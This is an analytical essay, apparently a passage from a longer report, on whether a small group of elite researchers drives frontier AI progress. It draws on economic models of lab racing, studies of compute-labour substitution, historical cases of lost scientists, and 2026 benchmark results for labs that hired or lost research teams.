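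### Two answers on spreading know-how

In both models, rivalry makes labs less safe, but the spread of know-how has opposite effects. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety falls when a follower learns its methods and closes the gap. If the two become exactly equal, the formula gives a safety level of zero. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

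The reason is that the two models differ in what a lab can gain by going faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can always get ahead by cutting corners, and they are most tempted to when they are evenly matched. Labs in Gan's model cannot get ahead once they publish everything, because a discovery at one helps all the others on the same day. Each lab's work also advances the shared frontier, so the lab has to weigh its share of the benefit against an equal share of the danger.

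Hiring looks more like the first case. A recruit brings a single rival what the old lab knew on the day they left, and both labs keep their later discoveries to themselves. Gan points out that even published findings bring back part of the contest if they come out late. However, the more often people change jobs, the sooner rivals learn of each other's discoveries. A lab that expected rivals to learn of every discovery within weeks would gain less from a head start and have less reason to rush for one. So a little movement between labs might make the race more dangerous, while a great deal might make it safer. This is again an inference, since neither model includes hiring or shows where the turning point would be.

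Armstrong and colleagues also suggest in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging, and lower enmity makes the leader safer at any given gap. Losing staff to a rival is unlikely to reduce enmity, judging by Mark Chen's reaction when Meta recruited from OpenAI.

Recruits also know how far their old lab has got, and in *Racing to the Precipice* this kind of information usually adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two companies can change speed at any time. Both face a growing risk of disaster when the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. If each company can hide its latest models for a while, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes a joint slowdown harder to maintain. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their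 safety level once and cannot react to each other's restraint, so openness cannot help them in this way.

Fudenberg and Koh also give a reason why a smaller lead could help. When the risk is high enough, the leader may pause while the follower catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader has less reason to wait if its rival is further behind. A follower that caught up by hiring could therefore bring a joint slowdown closer, as long as safety research had not fallen too far behind. When the risk is low, the two companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown, even if they start level.

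## Do a few hundred researchers set the pace of progress?

In the worked example of two labs, the result depended on how much researchers matter relative to chips, and on whether recruits bring know-how that their new lab lacks. People who hold the driver view think both factors matter a great deal, because so few people know how to build a frontier model. They are claiming both that few people can do this work now and that AI would advance much more slowly without them. The first claim could be true and the second false. Perhaps only 500 people have led a large training run because only a few companies could afford one, and someone who hasn't led one would do nearly as well with the same chips.

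It also matters whose progress would slow, and for how long. If a lab's best team leaves for a rival, the lab may lose a year while the field loses nothing. If all 500 retired tomorrow, the field would probably slow for a while. But their former colleagues would learn to do their work, and ten years later the difference might be small.

### How many people can do the work

The recruiter Aaron Sines estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide have built and trained a large model at a company such as OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind, according to Segye Ilbo. In China, a headhunter called York says that only 200 people can lead a large pretraining run, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. The same article reports that when ByteDance began to recruit leading researchers in earnest in 2024, its list of people it might want had only a few hundred names.

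Neither recruiter explained how they counted, and headhunters get more business when employers believe that talent is scarce. Their figures also measure experience rather than ability. Wallstreetcn points out that even at companies that can afford to train on ten thousand chips, only a few people get to direct such a run. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a company has good reason not to let a beginner try.

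The author lists of technical reports are easier to check, but they vary widely in length. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 contributors, while about 200 people wrote DeepSeek's main papers up to early 2025. Both companies were building large language models, so the lists probably reflect how each company divides work and gives credit more than how many people the work requires.

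In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors he had become somewhat more convinced that small teams of very talented people are best for frontier research. He said hundreds or thousands of people can improve Facebook or Instagram at once because the work divides into parts, but superintelligence needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. His argument is about team size, and it could be right even if many thousands of people were good enough to join such a team.

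Altman told CNBC the following month that the pool of capable people was much bigger than most people think. He guessed that OpenAI could find many thousands of them, and that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people worldwide could do the work. Both men had something to gain from their positions. Zuckerberg had to justify huge pay packages to shareholders, and Altman, who was losing staff to him, had reason to suggest that he could replace them.

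ByteDance seems to have planned for losing people. An employee quoted by Wallstreetcn says the company keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, more than the work requires, so that if a rival hires one whole team, the other can take over. This is expensive, and ByteDance could not do it if only one team in the country were capable of the work.

These few are part of a much larger group of AI researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US employment records to follow the careers of 42,000 people who publish mainly on AI or closely related subjects. About 7,500 of them worked in industry in 2001–2010, and about 18,000 in 2011–2021. Industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

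The study also shows that after 2017, the share of academics under 40 who moved each year to large companies at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to other companies stayed at 2.6%. Google reached that age at about that time, so part of the rise may come from its reclassification. The field has become concentrated in companies, and increasingly in big ones. But the data stop in 2021 and cannot show whether a few hundred people within those companies matter more than the rest.

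### Can chips replace researchers?

If a lab could make up for lost researchers by buying more chips, it would not depend much on any of them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 1, a lab uses twice as much compute per researcher. It doesn't change the mix if the elasticity is 0, much as a taxi company needs a driver for every car in service whatever drivers cost. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

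The worked example of two labs used an elasticity of 1, and so did *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier study of how AI might speed up research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the number from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

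ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so a doubling of relative wages would lead a lab to use six times as much compute per person. Researchers and chips then look like good substitutes.

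Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because a lab may need to test its ideas on models nearly as large as its best one. As the best models grow, each test costs more, and the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though the price of computing fell. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. In this version, researchers and experiments are almost perfect complements.

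The difference has large consequences. The table shows how the speed of a lab with a balanced mix of researchers and compute would change if its compute stayed the same. It uses the same weights as the worked example, 0.4 for researchers and 0.6 for compute. For an elasticity of 0, it treats the number of experiments a lab can run as fixed.

| Change in researchers | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
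|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten leave | −90% | −60% | −44% |
| Half leave | −50% | −24% | −22% |
| Number doubles | 0% | +32% | +37% |
| Number grows tenfold | 0% | +151% | +273% |

If researchers and experiments are complements, a lab suffers badly when its researchers leave but gains nothing from hiring more than it can keep busy. Poaching would then slow the lab that loses people more than it speeds up the lab that hires them, unless the hiring lab had idle chips. If researchers and experiments are substitutes, losing people does less harm and hiring extra people helps more.

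The data cannot show which version is right. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The size of the ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

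Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include that second estimate in their survey of the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and call the findings on substitution inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so they are partly judging their own work. The group proposes that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, or ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as many people, twice the compute, or both.

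The share of its budget that a lab spends on researchers is another clue to how much they add. If a lab divides its budget efficiently and spends a third of it on researchers, 1% more researchers would raise its research output by about a third of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight on researchers at 0.33, not far from the 0.4 in the worked example. But a lab's spending reflects only what its managers believe researchers are worth, and a bidding war raises researchers' share of spending even if they have become no more productive.

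All these calculations treat researchers as equally good, but the claim about a few hundred people depends on their being better than the rest. To show why extra staff cannot easily replace good judgement, Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. The best researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one learns from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two. The example assumes that the very good researchers all miss the same insight. If they think differently, a group of them might well find it, and Epoch AI concedes that researchers are somewhat diverse.

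Scientists have needed scarce computers at least once before. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how several countries tried to forecast the weather by computer after the Second World War. The eminent meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby returned to Sweden from the United States and invited former colleagues to join him as visitors. The Swedish government built a machine that was briefly the fastest in the world, and in 1954 Sweden became the first country to produce computer weather forecasts in real time.

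Japan had good researchers but no suitable computer. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University quickly published a series of papers, and one of its members spent two years with the leading American team. Yet Japan's weather agency could not produce regular computer forecasts until it obtained an IBM computer in 1959, and it began within the year. During the 1950s and early 1960s, almost a dozen of Syono's students left for American universities. Talent and machines look like complements here. But one person's influence also helped determine how the Swedish computer was used, since Rossby had to persuade the Swedish air force to pay for time on it.

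### Where better methods come from

Another way to judge how much individuals matter is to look at where past progress came from. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to divide differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: the compute used in training, improvements shared by all developers, the advantage of a particular company, and factors specific to a single model.

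Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold (roughly twelve doublings), while shared improvements in method were worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase (roughly three doublings). This is good evidence for the symptom view, since the leading companies got ahead mainly by using more chips.

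Methods mattered more for smaller models. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Even within one company, one model might use compute 41 times as efficiently as another. A lab that is short of chips therefore has more to gain from know-how than one with plenty.

Microsoft scores 60.5 and DeepSeek, which is famous for doing a lot with few chips, scores only 2.3, so these company figures may partly reflect how well a company's small models suit this test. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which may miss some of the later training that produces reasoning models. Although they find that compute explains most of the score, having the chips wouldn't necessarily have been enough to achieve it, because people had to make each of those enormous training runs work.

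In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, they removed them from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes they tested made the model less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested and others they found in the literature made small models less than 100 times as efficient.

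Much of the remaining gain appeared only with more compute. The biggest step was replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, with the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. The other step was the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected how developers balanced model size against training data. These two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured in proportional terms.

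Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper. If these two papers produced most of the improvement, a few researchers seem to matter a great deal, although all 30 worked with colleagues and built on earlier ideas, and someone else might have had the same insight a year or two later. Both papers were also public, so any lab could use the methods without hiring the people who found them. The gains then grew as companies bought more chips. The experiments behind these estimates of improvement used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

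A comparable discovery today might not become public so quickly. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with others who changed universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers and taking out more than six times as many patents, relative to those who stayed in academia. If a lab keeps a major discovery secret, its rivals may have to hire someone who knows how it works. Secrecy makes that person more valuable to rivals, but the field would advance faster if everyone could read about the idea.

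### Losing stars and training newcomers

*Superstar Extinction*, published in 2010 by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined what happened to the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died young and unexpectedly. Because the deaths were unrelated to how the co-authors' work was going, any later change in their output was probably a result of the loss. Their output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most among those who worked on similar ideas, so losing the star's thinking mattered more than losing the help of someone who worked nearby.

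Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied the effect on the field itself in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, their collaborators published less in the same area. Researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars. A field can therefore keep advancing, and change direction, after losing someone thought essential.

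In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, compares the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in the affected departments with those in departments that had lost nobody. Those who lost colleagues were no less productive, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

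The dismissals still harmed the universities. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared them with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments later recovered from the bombing, but the damage from losing scientists lasted. Losing stars did the most harm, because they had attracted other good scientists.

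Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Waldinger, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that US inventors took out 31% more patents in the émigrés' fields of chemistry. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields. The United States therefore gained part of what Germany lost, and an AI lab that hires a rival's team may benefit in the same way.

The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. University scientists published their results, so others could continue their work, while a researcher who leaves a frontier lab may take unpublished knowledge with them, although the lab keeps its code, its records and the rest of the team. Outsiders could enter a branch of biology with an ordinary grant, but outsiders to frontier AI may need chips worth billions of dollars. If the leading AI researchers retired, talented newcomers might therefore be unable to test their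 ideas.

DeepSeek, whose models came close to the best American ones in early 2025, shows that people without a background in the leading American labs can build such models once they have the resources. That year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

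This is strong evidence against the claim that progress depends on a fixed group of veterans. It is weaker evidence that progress could have happened without them, because DeepSeek built on the transformer and many other methods that researchers elsewhere had published. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would be another way to obtain know-how without hiring anyone. Reproducing an advance is easier than making it first, so a company might need fewer exceptional people to catch up than to stay ahead.

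### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so labs may come to need their researchers for different things. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff felt about four times as productive with its Claude Mythos Preview model. It also said that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Both figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, put their own gains lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

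Whether AI automation makes the best researchers matter more or less depends on what AI cannot yet do. Suppose a research project has ten essential steps that each take a person a week. If AI takes over eight of them at almost no cost, a researcher can finish five projects in the time that one used to take. The researcher becomes five times as valuable, but only because two steps still need a person. If AI learns those two as well, the lab can run projects without the researcher, whose work is then worth no more than the cost of the computing that can do it.

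*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalizes this reasoning. Research consists of many tasks that are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for neglecting another. Some tasks need a human, but their share shrinks as AI improves. How fast it shrinks is one of the model's main unknowns. If, for example, a 1% improvement in the technology shrank the human-only share by 1%, the share would halve each time the technology doubled. People would continue to limit the pace of research for a long time, but less and less.

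Epoch AI expects the best researchers to benefit, at least for now, as research shifts to directing large numbers of AI agents. Productivity could rise most for those with good intuition and experience of managing research. A researcher who chooses slightly better projects would be choosing them for thousands of agents. People who are good mainly at programming or running other people's experiments would have less to offer.

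This depends on whether judgement stays scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions. It gave research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks, to 20 models and 24 human experts who had recently worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI system did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

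The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Leading models' efficiency in computing time had doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months.

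Epoch AI argued that top researchers are valuable because they know which experiments to run, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill. But their problems were small, with quick and clear feedback. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. Nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving, which may be the rarest skill.

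The researchers also looked for original ideas in 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the result doesn't show that invention still depends on people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something as significant as the transformer.

Faster research still seems to need more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capability has made AI research about 9% more productive. If that figure exceeded roughly 15%, they estimate, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the 9% figure appears to be rising.

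If the share of research done by AI models keeps rising, poaching may matter less to the race. A researcher who changes labs can take along an understanding of what worked and what failed, but has to leave behind the old lab's unreleased model and the chips that run it.

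## What happened to labs that bought or lost research teams

If a few people matter as much as proponents of the driver view think, labs should gain on their rivals when they hire a strong team and fall behind when they lose one. Since 2025, several labs have gained or lost enough researchers to test this roughly. But every lab that bought a team also gave it many chips, and nobody can see how the lab would have done without the hires. Labs may also hire most eagerly after a failure, when their next model would probably have been better anyway.

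Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of about ten tests into its Intelligence Index. It often makes the index harder, which lowers the scores of existing models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 when it came out in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By September its score had fallen to 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Comparing a lab's score with the leader's on the same date is therefore safer than comparing it with the lab's own score from some months earlier.

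### Meta after the hiring drive

Before Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 18. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) concludes that Meta had essentially caught up with one release.

The jump from 18 to 52 overstates the new team's contribution. Maverick answered immediately, while Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and usually scores higher as a result. OpenAI had shown the value of this approach in 2024, so Meta would probably have adopted it with its old staff too. Other labs' models had also improved. GLM-5, from the much smaller Chinese company Z.ai, scored 50 on the same index a few weeks before Muse Spark came out.

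Meta's claim about efficiency is better evidence that the new team made a difference. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, including the model's design, the optimization method, and the choice of data. Meta then trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating compute to performance, and calculated that the new method needed less than a tenth as much compute as Maverick to reach the same performance. Buying more chips cannot by itself produce such a gain, although a lab needs chips to run the experiments that lead to it.

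Meta itself measured Muse Spark's tenfold gain in efficiency over Maverick. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the comparison. Maverick was also a disappointing model, which made a large gain easier to achieve. Mertens and colleagues found even wider gaps in efficiency between models from the same company, so a tenfold gain is large but not unheard of.

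Meta's models kept improving. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54, seven points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 took third place on 2 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched* puts Muse Wonder Full at 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

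On the latest version of the index, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 36, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*, and Muse Wonder scores 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Wonder Full scores 50, a gain of 14 points over Muse Spark 1.3 in under six weeks. More compute seems to account for a good part of that gain, though the team still had to make the larger training runs work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained both new models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It also credits their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which pretraining produces.

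Other things changed at Meta in the same period. Fortune (2026) reports that a second AI unit works alongside Wang's lab and supplies data to improve the models. Many observers saw this as a hedge by Zuckerberg. Meta also worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health training data. Some of its best-known recruits had left by the time the models improved most. Pang went to OpenAI in February, before Muse Spark came out, and Tulloch's departure became public a month before Muse Wonder. Meta may have needed them to rebuild its methods, but it does not seem to have needed them afterwards, at least for the next few models.

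### xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By the autumn of 2024 the company had a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model took first place on the Intelligence Index. This rise is consistent with the driver view, because the team was experienced, but also with the symptom view, because few start-ups could have afforded the chips.

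xAI kept its chips but had lost about half of its founders by February 2026. It lost its lead but remained competitive. On 7 June its Grok 4.3 ranked twelfth, about eight points behind the leader, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July with a score of 54, about six points behind the leader. In August, xAI (by then also known as SpaceXAI) was level with Meta for third place among American labs. This is weak evidence that the founders had been unnecessary, because the remaining staff could still use the founders' methods.

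Thinking Machines Lab had experienced people but far less money. Its first $2 billion from investors was about a seventh of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI alone. On 20 November, after losing many of its founding members to Meta and OpenAI, it released Inkling 2 Mini. The model is deliberately small, so it is unfair to compare its score of 20 on the index with the best model's 65. Artificial Analysis found no higher score among models that use as few parameters to process each word. Inkling 2 Mini is a "looped" transformer, an unusual design that passes text through the same layers several times.

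Murati's company can evidently still do original work without the people it lost. It has not built a model to rival the largest labs', possibly because those people left, it lacked the chips, or it chose to sell something else. Its first main product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the company's recent release as one of several aimed at lower costs.

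### Apple after Ruoming Pang

Apple looks like the clearest case of lasting harm. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left its AI organisation in 2025, according to Segye Ilbo. Not all of them were on Pang's team, but the team was so small that even a few departures mattered. In December Apple announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI since 2018, was stepping down. Amar Subramanya, who succeeded him as the executive in charge of models and AI research, came from Microsoft after 16 years at Google. The following month, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini.

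But the departures may have been a result of Apple's weakness as well as a cause. About a week before Pang's move became public, the press reported that Apple was considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for its voice assistant, Siri. Researchers who want to build a leading model have reason to leave a company that may soon buy one instead. Apple also earns most of its money from devices, so it could fall behind in AI research and still get the models it needed from a supplier. It is hard to measure how far its own models fell behind, because Apple builds them mainly for its own products.

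### Google after Jumper and Shazeer

Google's position in the index had fallen before its two best-known researchers left in June 2026. It led by four points in early 2026, but by 7 June, ten days before Shazeer announced his move, it had dropped to fourth, about four points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

TMTPost's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人* cites Google DeepMind employees who thought the lab had become an awkward third or even fourth in the industry. The article also describes Google's teams competing bitterly for chips. Yet in October 2025 Google had agreed to sell large amounts of its computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. As at Apple, problems inside the company may have encouraged people to leave.

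On Monday 22 June, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7% at one point, their worst day in about a year. TMTPost attributes the fall to the loss of the two men. At the day's low, Alphabet was worth over $200 billion less than before the weekend, a drop more than seventy times what Google reportedly paid in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and part of his team. Investors are unlikely to have valued two employees that highly, so if the departures did cause the fall, investors probably took them as a sign of wider trouble at Google.

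The timing of the fall in Alphabet's shares fits Jumper's departure better than Shazeer's. American exchanges were closed on 19 June for a holiday, so Monday was investors' first chance to react to Jumper's announcement. They had already had a trading day to react to Shazeer's. They may have worried only when a second famous scientist left, or the fall may have had nothing to do with either man. Isolating the effect of the departures would require subtracting the movement of other technology shares that day and allowing for any other news about Alphabet.

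Google's models fell further behind over the summer. In August its best models were roughly 15 points behind the leaders, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. But Google released no large new model between February and the end of September, while rivals released several. Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

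Google therefore led again four months after losing two of its most celebrated scientists. If investors sold their shares because they expected its models to fall behind, they were too pessimistic about the next few months. The recovery suggests that a company with thousands of contributors and its own chips can absorb such a loss, at least for a while. However, training and testing a large model takes many months, so Shazeer may well have helped design the Gemini 4 models before he left. The effect of his absence would appear in later models. Jumper's best-known work was on proteins, so his departure would hardly affect Google's score on a general index of language models.

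TMTPost also repeats a Silicon Valley story that Shazeer found a deep-seated bug in Gemini when he came back to Google in 2024, and that fixing it made training much more efficient. This is hearsay, but it is a plausible example of how one person could be worth a great deal to a lab. It also helps explain why losing him might do little immediate damage, since Google still has the corrected code.

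DeepMind was losing people before its departures made headlines. TMTPost cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that almost eleven people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025 for each one who went the other way. Yet DeepMind kept 78% of its staff over two years, close to Anthropic's 80% and well above OpenAI's 67% and Meta's 64%. Even a lopsided flow between two labs can involve only a small share of the larger one's staff. Google's next two large models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both entered the index in first place.

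### Do methods move with people?

The clearest accounts of know-how moving between labs come from China. According to Wallstreetcn, researchers there use the word "recipe" for the size of a model, the mix of data, the order of training and the tricks that make it work. Zhou Chang led Alibaba's work on pretraining models that handle images as well as text, then moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024. Wallstreetcn credits him with a rapid advance there that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a main contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, joined Moonshot AI in 2026 and worked on training its Kimi K3 model for programming, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths.

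People in the industry told these success stories afterwards, and the stories don't show how much of each recipe was new to the company that hired the researcher behind it. ByteDance had plenty of chips and other researchers, and might have made the same advance a few months later. Cheng is one of many people named on the Kimi K3 report.

Know-how can also spread when nobody changes jobs. Some candidates describe their team's methods when they interview at a rival lab, and Wallstreetcn calls this the most common way for technical details to leak.

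Studies of patents give firmer numbers, though for inventors in general, not AI researchers. *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), by the economists Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, examined how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring that inventor, compared with similar patents whose inventors had not moved. Hiring the inventor raised the company's citations of the earlier patents by about 219%. But almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own work, and that share stayed high for years, so their colleagues learned less from them than the total suggests.

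When a recruit leaves again, the lab loses much of what it paid for if most of the knowledge stayed with that person. If colleagues have absorbed the knowledge, the lab can carry on, as Meta seems to have done without Pang. Frontier labs may absorb it faster than the companies in the patent study because their researchers work on the same model and share code. Patent citations also record only what a company published, and the most useful part of a training recipe may be an unpublished list of things not to try.

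A company may learn most from hiring people whose expertise differs from its own. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu's *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003) found this among engineers. By that reasoning, Meta, whose methods were weak in 2025, had more to learn from OpenAI's researchers than OpenAI would have had from Meta's. The finding also suggests that the leading labs will learn less from hiring one another's researchers as their methods become more alike.

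Star employees do not always perform as well after changing employers. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed leading stock analysts who changed banks. Their performance usually dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who brought colleagues with them or moved to a bank with better resources had no significant drop. A stock analyst's job is very different from training a model, but the result gives labs a reason to hire several members of a team together, as Meta did with the three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office. It also suggests that a recruit's achievements depend partly on the new lab's chips and colleagues.

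### How closely the labs follow one another

If methods spread quickly, no lab should keep a large lead for long. Meta's and Google's best scores in 2026 are some evidence for this.

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Meta's best | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 57 (Google) | 52 | 57 |
| August | 61 (Anthropic) | 54 | about 46 |
| Mid-October | 58 (Anthropic) | 56 | 53 |
| 28 October | 59 (Google) | 50 | 59 |
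| 18 November | 65 (Anthropic) | 50 | 61 |

Only the last two rows use the same version of the index, so the gaps in the other rows are not strictly comparable. But the lead changed hands several times, and labs that had fallen behind caught up within months. In mid-July the top three models came from three companies and were only three points apart, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Six labs had a model above 50, compared with two in early June. By 18 November, Google's newest model was third, a point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

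Some of this closeness depends on the tests, and labs behind the leader may look closer on familiar tests than they really are. In mid-October Meta's best model was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced a version of the index with several new or harder tests. Questions or answers that are not public make up the basis for 60% of the new version. The same two models were eight points apart on it, according to the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

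Ordinary users see smaller differences. The website Arena asks people to choose between answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by their votes. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google held the first three places and Meta the fourth in the week to 22 November. Meta's model was 16 points behind Google's top model, so users would prefer Google's answer about 52% of the time. These votes measure which answers people like, and a lab can be months behind in automating research while its chatbot is just as pleasant to use.

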